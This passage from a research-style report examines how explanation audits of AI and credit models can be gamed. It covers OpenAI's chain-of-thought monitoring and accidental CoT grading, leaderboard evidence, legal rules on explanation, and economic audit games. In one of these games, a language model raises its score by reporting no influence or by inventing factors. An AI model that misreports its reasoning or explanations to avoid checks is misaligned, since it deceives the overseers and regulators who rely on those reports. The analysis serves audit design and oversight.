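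These results don't show what happens when a provider has something to hide. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in their setting relates to cases where a model has a reason to misreport. They also suggest using their score as a training incentive, which would put it under the same pressure as the other metrics. Because the score is an average, a bank's model could describe itself accurately in ordinary cases, conceal its use of the postal code in a few, and still score almost as well.

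### Laboratory policies on training against reasoning

Some AI developers inspect chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, so they have their own reason not to train models to write reasoning that looks good. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitoring as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. In a statement that Brockman (2026) reposted on 8 May, OpenAI wrote that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its outputs. A penalty might remove the bad reasoning from the text without changing the behaviour.

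In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought in training, and that this affected released models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, had listed accidental pressure as one reason chains of thought might become less informative. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's analysis of the incidents, reported no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI expects that enough pressure of this kind would degrade monitorability, and it still has a policy of avoiding such grading.

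These incidents, unlike the experiments on gaming, are evidence of what a provider has done, but the provider reported them itself and they involved no outside audit score. The policy also covers the reasoning that OpenAI monitors, which may not be the explanation a customer or regulator receives. A company could avoid training the chain of thought and still train the final explanation on an audit metric.

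Outsiders would struggle to tell from the finished text whether a developer had followed such a policy. OpenAI shared an early draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, an outside research group. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* welcomed the disclosure and said that OpenAI had revised the draft to address Redwood's most important criticisms. The review calls for AI companies to make it a regular policy to get outside feedback on the risks of their deployments, including some external accountability for whether their evidence is adequate.

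## What is known from leaderboards, legal notices and real audits

Beyond OpenAI's disclosures, field evidence on explanations comes from a public leaderboard, Facebook's ad explanations and the letters US lenders send when they refuse credit. New York City's law on hiring tools adds evidence from real audits, but these test for bias and do not check explanations. None of this evidence documents a firm gaming a faithfulness metric in a real audit. This does not show that firms wouldn't do so, because none of these audits or legal duties uses such a metric.

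### A leaderboard that scores explanations

HotpotQA is a public benchmark in which a system answers a question using parts of ten Wikipedia articles. It must also select the sentences that support its answer, and those sentences serve as its explanation. The leaderboard compares both with the choices of human annotators, on a test set that developers cannot see. Precision is the share of the system's selection that matches the annotators' selection, and recall is the share of the annotators' selection that the system found. The ranking uses joint F1:

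joint precision = answer precision × sentence precision

joint recall = answer recall × sentence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

One question is about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. A system gave the correct area but selected only one of the two supporting sentences, plus an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. The answer scores 1 on both precision and recall, and the selected sentences score 0.5 on both, so the joint F1 is 0.5.

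Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tested whether systems with higher scores gave people better explanations. They took ten real systems from the leaderboard and built five artificial entries from the annotators' data, including one that paired correct answers with random sentences. They recruited 75 US crowdworkers, five for each entry. Each worker saw one system's output on 25 questions and rated whether the explanations helped them judge the answer and understand how the system reached it. The workers also rated the system's usability and the mental effort it took.

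The researchers compared the leaderboard's scores with these ratings using Kendall's tau, which counts how often two measures put a pair of systems in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Most of the correlations were below 0.5. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two measures order three-quarters of the pairs the same way, while unrelated measures would agree on about half. Schuff and colleagues cite similar results for written explanations. In one earlier study, the best of ten automatic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. In another, the best of 11 reached 0.39, although two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

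The table compares joint F1 with the workers' usability ratings for some of the entries.

| Entry | Joint F1 | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' own answers and sentences | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| AMGN | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| HGN | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| SAE | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| IRC | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GRN | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Correct answers with every sentence supplied | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The five real systems rank in roughly the same order on both measures, but the artificial entries do not fit this pattern. Workers found all the sentences from the articles slightly more usable than only those the annotators considered relevant, though a gap of 0.03 means little with five raters per entry.

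Schuff and colleagues also calculated the correlations over a moving 12-month window of submissions. Over about three years, the correlation between joint F1 and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, with joint F1 becoming a worse guide to what people found useful as more developers built systems to score well on it.

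This is the closest measured case to the gaming of an explanation audit, but it covers only ten systems over three years, which leaves three or four in an average window. Four systems form six pairs, so tau moves by 0.33 when one pair changes order. Later systems may also have had similar scores, which would weaken the correlation even if the score were still as valid as before. The study had no comparable leaderboard without a published score to show what would have happened anyway. It also contains no evidence that any developer used a trick, and a score can lose its value for other reasons.

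Joint F1 also doesn't measure faithfulness, because it rewards sentences that human annotators would choose, whether or not the system relied on them. Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful and study only how people perceive them. The result is evidence that a public explanation score can become less useful under ordinary competition, which makes a similar decline in a faithfulness metric more plausible.

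They recommend regularly checking scores against human judgements and reporting several scores without averaging them. Their alternative leaderboard ranks a system first if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On the human ratings, eight entries tied for first, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct sentences. This ranking is too lenient for an auditor to use as a pass mark.

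### Facebook's ad explanations

Facebook introduced its ad explanations after users and policymakers raised privacy complaints about targeted advertising. A button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" gave a reason for each ad, and a separate page listed what Facebook had inferred about the user. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) examined both in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*.

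Privacy International's summary, which has the same title, describes how the researchers ran controlled ad campaigns. As the advertisers, they knew which audience they had asked for and could compare it with the reason Facebook gave. They found that the ad explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Quartz reports, for example, that one explanation cited the user's location even though the researchers had not specified a location.

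An incomplete explanation could mean that Facebook did the minimum. Citing a condition that the advertiser never set is worse, because it makes the explanation inaccurate. But the error does not show that Facebook wanted to mislead anyone, since the cause may have been a template that always mentioned a location.

In its response, as reported by Quartz, Facebook referred to people's dislike of "creepiness". It said, for example, that people preferred to hear that they were seeing an ad because they were loyal to a brand, and not because of their exact purchases. It also said they wanted specific explanations that they could interpret. A company that chooses reasons by how comfortable they make people feel is optimising for plausibility, which can make its explanations less faithful even when nobody is scoring them.

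Advertisers, as well as the company that supplies the explanation, may want to influence it. In response to the concern that a malicious advertiser might try to obscure its targeting, Facebook said it aimed to catch such attempts when it reviewed ads before publication.

The study shows that a major provider, Facebook, gave inaccurate explanations to real users. It doesn't show that Facebook gamed a metric, since there was no audit score to raise. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since moved much of its ad targeting from advertisers' choices to AI, so the findings describe an older system. The same test would also reveal less today, because an advertiser's settings explain less of why a particular person sees an ad.

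### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, in an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must comply even if their complex algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons.

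The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the sample forms that lenders can use, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusal. Ticking a reason is enough only if it is specific and a principal reason for the refusal. Under this reading, a bank whose model refused an applicant mainly because of a postal code could not tick "income" just because it was the closest item on the list.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the agency revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month. The National Consumer Law Center marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn in its online library but introduces the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) without a similar notice, which is weak evidence that the second circular remains in effect. The underlying duty comes from the Act and Regulation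 B, so withdrawing guidance does not remove it.

Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones, but it sets no numerical score. It also lets lenders choose how to select those reasons, so a bank can pick a convenient method without having any faithfulness metric to optimise.

The circulars set out what lenders must do but include no data on the notices lenders actually send. To find out whether real notices are faithful, a researcher would need a sample of them, the matching application files and access to the model that made each decision. With the notices alone, a researcher could count how often lenders cite each reason but could not tell whether any reason was correct.

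### What European law requires of an explanation

In February 2025, the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a similar dispute in Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on case C-203/22, states that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

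CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), adds that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice, but does not have to disclose the algorithm. Business secrecy is not an absolute defence, since the company may have to give the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judgment's headnote also lists verification of the accuracy of the information provided. To verify an explanation, a court would need a way to test it, and an expert might propose a faithfulness metric.

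Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right can apply even when a human is involved, while Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, covers only fully automated decisions.

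On the wording of the law, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives as the date when the Act became generally applicable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and for systems used in areas such as credit and employment they now apply from 2 December 2027. However, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation does not amend or postpone it.

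Two other provisions could delay the practical effect of Article 86. It covers high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. A bank that has used the same credit model for years might argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until it redesigns the model. It is uncertain how a court would reconcile these provisions, although the bank would still have duties under the GDPR.

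The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. The Office can order operators to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. Operators can face fines if they answer a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, including a misleading explanation. Most banks' own credit models would fall outside this supervision.

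The Court's ruling, Article 86 and the US rules all describe what an explanation should achieve without prescribing a faithfulness metric. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues observed that EU law contained several duties to provide information about algorithms but left unclear how to implement them technically. The newer rules still do not require a bank to measure comprehensiveness or reach a certain score. Developers already have an incentive to game faithfulness metrics wherever a benchmark or customer ranks explanations by score. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant would have that incentive only if a supervisor or court adopted such a test.

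### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. As *Auditing Work* (2024) describes, these employers must hire an independent auditor each year and post the numerical results. They must also post a notice with the job listing.

This is a bias audit. It compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and does not examine the reasons for any decision. AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, gives the main measure:

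impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. A ratio below 0.80 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. The law is still useful evidence about explanation audits because it shows how companies respond when they know the measure in advance and must publish the result.

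Most of the employers that researchers checked had published neither audit reports nor notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent). An earlier search by Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public results from only five companies.

These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish, and outsiders usually can't tell which tools an employer uses. An employer with no published report may be outside the law's scope, may interpret that scope narrowly, or may be ignoring the law.

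The city's own checks did little to distinguish between these possibilities. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller criticized, among other things, poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to AI Audits USA, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group.

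Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 employer audit reports that were publicly available in early November 2024. Reports like these could provide a rough test for gaming. If employers adjusted their tools or data until they passed, many impact ratios might fall just above 0.80 and few just below. But there could also be few ratios below 0.80 because employers with poor results chose not to publish. An excess just above 0.80 would be better evidence of gaming, though it could also mean that employers had made their tools fairer.

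Many providers would have little reason to game an explanation audit that was as easy to avoid as this one appears to be. Training a model on the auditor's score or building a detector takes work and could leave evidence. It is easier to claim that the law does not apply, or to wait for an inspector who may never come. Gaming becomes more attractive when a provider cannot avoid the audit and faces a penalty for a low score.

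### Gaming and minimal compliance

A provider games an audit when it chooses an explanation because of the score it will receive. Minimal compliance means supplying as little as the rules allow. Both can produce the same refusal letter. For example, a bank might tell nearly every refused applicant that their debts are too high. It may have tested several drafts and found that this sentence scores best in a test where the supervisor deletes the debt field, or its legal department may have approved the sentence years ago and never reconsidered it.

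To show that the bank was gaming the audit, an investigator would need evidence that it knew which score the audit used and chose a less faithful explanation over an available, more faithful one to improve that score. The letter contains none of this evidence. A defendant in the COMPAS simulation would likewise not have seen the statements that the provider rejected. In a real case, the evidence would be in draft letters, test logs and internal messages, which providers rarely publish.

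Each field study lacks part of what an investigator would need. HotpotQA developers knew which score they were aiming for, but the benchmark has no record of which sentences their systems relied on. The Facebook researchers knew what targeting they had requested, but Facebook had no score to raise. The New York audits use a known measure but contain no explanations. Outsiders studying credit notices normally have neither the model nor the rejected drafts.

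A change in the rules could provide better evidence. Suppose a supervisor announces a deletion test for some banks but not others. Before the announcement, both groups cite debt in about 60 per cent of refusals. A year later, the tested banks cite it in 80 per cent and the others in 63 per cent. The difference of 17 percentage points would suggest that the test had changed what banks wrote.

It would not show whether the letters had become less faithful. Some banks might have responded to the test by replacing vague letters with accurate ones about debt, while others might have cited debt only because it scored well. To tell these two groups apart, the supervisor would have to check the letters against the models with a method the banks had not prepared for.

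## An economic model of a regulator who sees only a summary of the model

Without field evidence on how banks would respond to an explanation test, economic theory can at least show the best response for a bank with given aims. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal sets rules for an agent whose aims differ from its own and whose actions it cannot fully observe. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021, revised 2023 and 2024), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess treat a regulator as the principal and a lender as the agent. They ask what the regulator should inspect when the lender's model is too complicated to examine in full, and whether it should allow such models at all.

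### The rules of the game

The regulator first announces which short summary of the model it will inspect and what values the summary must have. The lender then picks any model whose summary has those values. The lender therefore always knows the test, and the paper does not address whether the regulator should keep it secret.

The summary is a linear projection. Someone runs the model on a population of applicants and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from a few chosen variables. The fitted coefficients are the summary:

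summary of model f = the coefficients b₀, b₁, …, bₖ that minimise the average of (f(x) − b₀ − b₁x₁ − … − bₖxₖ)²

LIME fits a similar formula, but to altered copies of one applicant's file. The projection uses ordinary applicants, so a detector for altered inputs would find none.

Many different models have the same summary, so the regulator always misses something. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that no choice of summary can avoid this. For any model and any tolerated error, every explanation below a certain complexity exceeds that error. A law demanding "full explainability" would require an explanation as complex as the model.

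A projection also differs from the explanations in a bank's letters. It describes how the predictions vary with postal code, whichever fields the model uses. If the bank deleted the postal code but kept other fields that are correlated with it, the coefficient on postal code would still show the pattern. That helps a regulator who worries about location, but refused applicants could not learn from it why they were refused. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "explanation" loosely.

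Their Proposition 1 gives the lender's best response. It assumes that the lender wants the most accurate predictions (the lowest mean squared error) and that the regulator knows the population of applicants. The lender then chooses:

f̂(x) = x_S·β_P + [f_A(x) − x_S·β_A]

Here x_S stands for the inspected variables, β_P for the coefficients the regulator requires, f_A for the model the lender would choose if left alone, and β_A for the summary of that model. The lender uses the required coefficients on the inspected variables and keeps the rest of its preferred model. The part in brackets is uncorrelated with the inspected variables, so the lender has no reason to change it, whatever coefficients the regulator sets.

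The summary in this game is always correct, so the lender can pass only by adapting its model. A real provider might also try misreporting what its model does.

### An example with debt and postal codes

The paper illustrates the proposition with two independent yes-or-no variables. In a version for the bank, with invented numbers, D is 1 for the half of applicants who have high debts. P is 1 for the 30 per cent who live in postal codes that the bank marks down. Any model that estimates default risk from these two facts has the form:

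risk = c₀ + c₁(D − 0.5) + c₂(P − 0.3) + c₁₂(D − 0.5)(P − 0.3)

The coefficient c₀ is the average risk, c₁ and c₂ are the effects of debt and postal code, and c₁₂ lets the effect of debt differ between areas. The bank prefers c₀ = 0.40, c₁ = 0.30, c₂ = 0.20 and c₁₂ = 0. The regulator prefers the same values, except that it would give up some accuracy to have c₂ = 0.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Risk in the bank's preferred model | Risk in the regulator's preferred model |
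|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, other postal code | 35% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Low debt, marked-down postal code | 15% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| High debt, other postal code | 35% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| High debt, marked-down postal code | 15% | 0.69 | 0.55 |

If the regulator inspects debt, it controls c₀ and c₁, while the bank controls c₂ and c₁₂. In both models, the average risk is 0.25 for applicants with low debt and 0.55 for those with high debt, so the bank passes without changing anything. If the regulator had demanded a debt effect of 0.20, the bank would have complied and still kept its full postal code effect of 0.20.

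If the regulator inspects the postal code instead, it controls c₀ and c₂, and the bank controls c₁ and c₁₂. The regulator can now require c₂ = 0. Because the two sides agree on everything else, the bank's best response is the model the regulator wanted.

### General and targeted summaries

Most explanation tools try to describe a model as well as possible on average. Blattner and colleagues call a summary built this way an agnostic explainer, or a "general summary" in plainer terms. If limited to one variable, a general summary of the bank's model would use debt, which accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in the model's scores, but the regulator would learn nothing about the one point in dispute.

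A targeted summary uses the variables that best predict the difference between the lender's preferred model and the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the lender and regulator want different predictions for the same population, no other summary of the same length serves the regulator better. For a regulator concerned about racial gaps, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's race, even if they predict default poorly.

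If the regulator can observe race directly, the best summary is the average score for each group, a result that Blattner and colleagues credit to Kleinberg and colleagues. The audit is then much like New York's impact ratio and needs no explanation of the model. A summary of other variables is more useful when nobody records each applicant's race, but the regulator still needs some data that include race to learn which variables predict it.

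### Results on US credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit-bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80 per cent of the files for training and the rest for testing. The lender's model used 518 variables and combined many small decision trees to predict default within two years. The regulator also wanted accurate scores, but disliked differences in average score between minority borrowers and others.

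Each summary had five variables, and the lender approved anyone with an estimated repayment probability of at least 85 per cent. The researchers calculated the lender's response from the formula in Proposition 1, and no real lender took part.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no audit | 4.5 | 0.101 | 0.0934 |
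| Lender's choice, general summary | 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's choice, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable model, lender sets it | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable model, regulator sets it | 1.0 | 0.035 | 0.1142 |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap, but the general one had already removed most of it. The variables in credit records overlap far more than the two in the example, so a limit on how scores vary with past delinquency also affects how they vary with race. The general summary consisted mostly of signs of past trouble, such as late payments and debts sent to collectors. The targeted one included signs of access to credit, such as a person's average card limit. In the lender's unaudited model, a higher limit went with a lower predicted risk of default. With the coefficient the regulator required, it went with a slightly higher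 one.

In their introduction, Blattner and colleagues write that a very simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but in their results table, 1.0 point is the gap that remains when the regulator sets the simple model. The remaining gap is 1.8 points when the lender sets it, so the reductions are about 3.5 and 2.8 points. The simple models still do worse than either audited model on approvals, but by much less than the introduction suggests.

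The regulator's simple model has a slightly smaller gap in average scores than the model with the targeted summary (0.035 against 0.040). A regulator that put enough weight on this gap would prefer the simple model despite its larger errors. The gap matters because lenders can use scores to set interest rates and credit limits as well as to approve applications, and because the approval gap depends on the cut-off.

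Blattner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from the audit as small. The unaudited model explained about 28 per cent of the variation in repayment, and the model with the targeted summary explained about 21 per cent. A commercial credit score alone had the same error as the model with the targeted summary, 0.1031. A lender could reasonably question whether to build a model with 518 variables if the audit leaves it no more accurate than a score it can buy.

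The groups are also approximate, because the researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. This method is more likely to misclassify minority borrowers who live in mostly white areas. Blattner and colleagues doubt that such errors change their conclusions, but the gap between the real groups could be larger than the near-zero gap between the inferred ones.

In a second exercise, the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The lender's error in a recession fell from 0.178 to 0.156 with either summary. The choice hardly mattered because much the same credit problems predict default in general and in a recession.

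Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator both prefer the audited complex model to any simple one. The results of their second exercise support this only if the regulator would choose the simple model. The lender gives a recession 20 per cent of the weight, so its overall error is 0.131 with the complex model audited through the targeted summary, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with a simple model it chooses itself.

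### When a simple model is the better rule

Some researchers want regulators to require models that people can read in full. Blattner and colleagues cite Rudin's 2019 call for less complex models as an example. In their game, a simple model gives the regulator complete control, because the summary and the model are the same thing. But the model ignores everything outside its few variables.

Their Theorem 1 compares the two losses. The regulator does better with a complex model and a summary when:

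smallest average of (f_A − f_P − x_S·b)² < smallest average of (f_P − x_T·b)²

The regulator's preferred model is f_P, the inspected variables are x_S, and the simple model may use only the variables x_T. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary does not capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's preferred model that a simple model cannot reproduce.

In the bank example, the regulator's preferred model uses only debt, so a simple model can reproduce it and the right side is 0. If the regulator allows a complex model and inspects debt, the left side is the whole disagreement over postal codes, 0.20² × 0.21 = 0.0084, so the simple model is better for the regulator.

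Suppose the developer and the regulator also want the model to use the applicant's years in the current job, which are unrelated to debt or postal code and add 0.02 to the variance of the scores. A simple model restricted to debt can't use this information, so the right side rises to 0.02 and the complex model is better even with the wrong summary. If years in the job added only 0.005, the simple model would be better than a complex model audited on debt but worse than one audited on postal code, where the left side is 0.

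The condition therefore favours interpretable models when the extra variables add little that the regulator values, or when the disagreement is large and spread over too many variables for a short summary to capture.

It never favours them when the two sides agree on the best prediction for each person and differ only in whose predictions matter most. For example, a hospital might buy a screening tool that its vendor tuned for younger patients. With enough data, a flexible model can give the best estimate for every kind of patient, which suits both sides. Removing a variable would create a conflict, because the best compromise would then depend on the mix of patients.

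The lending results may overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model, because the "simple" model is a regression on five variables. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the decision trees' 0.0934. Most of the simple model's lost accuracy therefore came from discarding variables rather than from using a linear formula. Blattner and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with ten and twenty variables.

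However, a linear model with hundreds of overlapping variables would be hard to read. When the researchers used the summary variables to predict minority status, two nearly interchangeable fields about missing card data got coefficients of −89.2 and +89.2, so their effects almost cancel out. Someone who saw only one of the coefficients would badly misjudge that field's importance.

Theorem 1 also leaves out two benefits of simple models that matter to an explanation audit. With a five-variable model, the bank can tell each applicant exactly how the score arose, and it has no room to hide special behavior on test inputs. A complex model that passes a summary test offers neither benefit, and the bank's refusal letters would still need a separate check.

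A regulator could also make complex models more expensive without banning them. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a marketing paper, compares a firm's profit minus its expected regulatory penalty under a black box and under a policy people can understand. If the black box earned $3 million more but raised the expected penalty by $4 million, the firm would voluntarily give up the black box.

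### What the regulator has to know

A targeted summary works only if the regulator knows where its interests and the lender's diverge. In the bank example, a regulator that wrongly suspected the treatment of debt would inspect debt, find nothing wrong and approve the model. In the lending exercise, the researchers had this information because they trained the regulator's preferred model on the same data as the lender's. A real supervisor would need comparable data to choose the variables and set the required coefficients. Blattner and colleagues extend the result to a regulator with only rough beliefs about the population, but those beliefs still have to point in the right direction.

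*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes looking for conflicts of interest in the types of error a system makes and in how its decisions vary across groups. A supervisor might find that a bank refuses unusually many applicants from one area. Showing that these refusals were errors would be harder, since nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues suggest adding fines for bad outcomes, but note that it is hard to tell bad choices from bad luck by outcomes alone.

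The regulator also has to predict what the lender wants. The lender in the game wants every score to be accurate, but a real bank may care only about whom it approves. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 0.50, and the regulator requires the same average risk in both kinds of postal code. Among 100 applicants from ordinary areas, the bank scores 50 at 0.25 and 50 at 0.55, an average of 0.40. Among 100 from marked-down areas, it scores 25 at 0.07 and 75 at 0.51, which also averages 0.40. The bank meets the requirement but approves half of the first group and only a quarter of the second.

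The proposition rules this out only because such scores are inaccurate and the lender in the game dislikes inaccuracy. A regulator could prevent this by summarising decisions instead of scores. Blattner and colleagues mention this extension and expect it to give similar results.

### Whether the summary is reliable

The game uses one exact formula for the summary, but practical tools do not always agree. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) found such disagreements when they tested explanation tools, including LIME, SHAP and products from seven companies, on lending models. Different measures of disparity also ranked the models differently, so a regulator concerned about racial gaps still has to choose how to measure them.

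They also asked the companies how to make the models less discriminatory. Two responses recommended dropping the variables that the tools had identified as the main drivers of disparities. Dropping them did not significantly improve fairness and made predictions considerably worse. Automated searches for models with both good predictions and small disparities did better.

That result suggests that a regulator should not ban variables just because a tool lists them as important. It does not count against targeted summaries, which leave every field available and limit how much the final scores may vary with the inspected fields.

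To check a summary, a regulator needs the model's predictions. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) explains that Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's datasets and, in limited circumstances, its source code. Article 74 does not normally let them run new data through the model. The regulator could instead compute a linear projection from predictions the bank had already made, but it would have to get those from the bank and trust that they came from the model in use.

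## A game in which the auditor can check only some of the stated reasons

The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' game inspects a summary of the whole model, which reveals little about the reasons in any one refusal letter. Testing those reasons takes several runs of the model for each factor, so a supervisor with thousands of letters could test only some of the reasons. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of what to test as a game. The auditor announces a score and an audit rule, which sets the parts of an explanation it will check and how often. The provider then gives the explanation with the highest expected score. In the paper, the provider is a language model that explains its own answers, but the reasoning also applies to a bank's letters.

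### Influence and the quadratic score

An explanation in this game gives each factor a number between 0 and 1 for its influence:

influence = probability that the decision changes when the auditor replaces that factor with another value

Suppose the supervisor replaces an applicant's postal code with another drawn at random from a list, and half of the possible replacements would turn the refusal into an approval. The postal code then has an influence of 0.5, and a truthful explanation reports 0.5. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar measure based on inserting words, as in the Counterfactual Test.

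The auditor estimates the influence from a few replacements and scores each factor that it checks:

score = −(reported influence − measured influence)²

The best possible score is 0. If the bank reports 0.5 and two of three replacements change the decision, it scores −(0.500 − 0.667)², or about −0.028.

This is a version of the Brier score, a standard proper scoring rule. A score is proper if its expected value is highest when the reporter states what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) notes that the Brier score can elicit an average, which suits this purpose because influence is an average of yes-or-no results.

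The expected score for a checked factor has two parts:

expected score = −(reported − true influence)² − true influence × (1 − true influence) ÷ number of replacements

The last term is noise. With three replacements, the measured influence can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful report of 0.5 never matches it exactly. The average loss from noise in this case is 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 0.083. This loss disappears when the true influence is 0 or 1, because every replacement then gives the same result.

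The bank's report does not affect the noise in a check. If the auditor checks every factor, or checks each one with a fixed probability, the bank can improve its expected score only by reporting more accurately. Zhang and colleagues call this report-independent auditing and prove that a truthful report is the only optimal one, as long as every factor has some chance of being checked.

### Why silence can score better than the truth

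An auditor with limited time might prefer to check the factors that the bank calls important. Under proportional auditing, each factor's chance of being checked depends on its share of the total reported influence. The bank can therefore use what it reports to avoid a check and the noise that comes with it.

This example follows from the paper's formulas but does not appear in the paper. Debt and postal code each have an influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check one factor with three replacements. If the bank accurately reports 0.5 for both, the auditor checks one of them and the expected score is −0.083. If the bank falsely reports 0 for both, the rule triggers no check and the bank gets a better score of 0.

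Researchers had already found this problem in forecasting. When forecasts determine which of several actions someone takes, nobody sees what the other actions would have led to. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that simply applying a standard proper score does not produce honest forecasts then.

The advantage of total silence also depends on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that a report of no influence from any factor triggers no checks. A supervisor could easily check such reports at random. US lenders must also give specific reasons for a refusal, so a bank could more realistically leave out one awkward factor than all of them.

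### Why a bonus for naming factors invites invented ones

The auditor could try to discourage silence by adding a bonus whenever it checks a factor that the bank has named. Zhang and colleagues show that this encourages the bank to name factors with no influence.

Suppose the bonus is 0.25 in the same example. If the bank reports the influence of debt and postal code truthfully, a check on either now earns it 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167 on average. The bank could also claim an influence of 0.15 for the applicant's number of previous addresses, which actually has no influence. A factor with no influence has no noise, so a check on it earns 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275. Adding the invented factor diverts some checks from the real ones and raises the bank's expected total from 0.167 to 0.175.

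### How large a share of checks must ignore the report

Zhang and colleagues recommend a mixed rule. The auditor spreads part of its budget, which they call a floor, over all the factors regardless of the report, and uses the rest on the factors reported as important. This need not increase the total number of checks.

In the two-factor example, let a be the share of the budget in the floor. A truthful bank still scores −0.083, since each factor has a 50 per cent chance of being checked under either part of the rule. A silent bank is now checked with probability a. It reported 0 for a factor whose influence is 0.5, so a check lowers its score by 0.25 for the error and 0.083 for noise, or one-third in total. The silent bank therefore scores −a/3, and the truthful bank scores higher only if a is more than 0.25.

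Zhang and colleagues found that a much smaller floor was enough on their data. With 10 per cent of the budget in the floor, a simulated provider reported 98.4 per cent of factors truthfully. The proof in their appendix explains the difference, because the floor needed to make truth better than silence depends on the influences. When all the factors have the same influence, the formula simplifies to:

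minimum floor = (1 − influence) ÷ (1 − influence + number of replacements × influence)

The table applies it to several cases.

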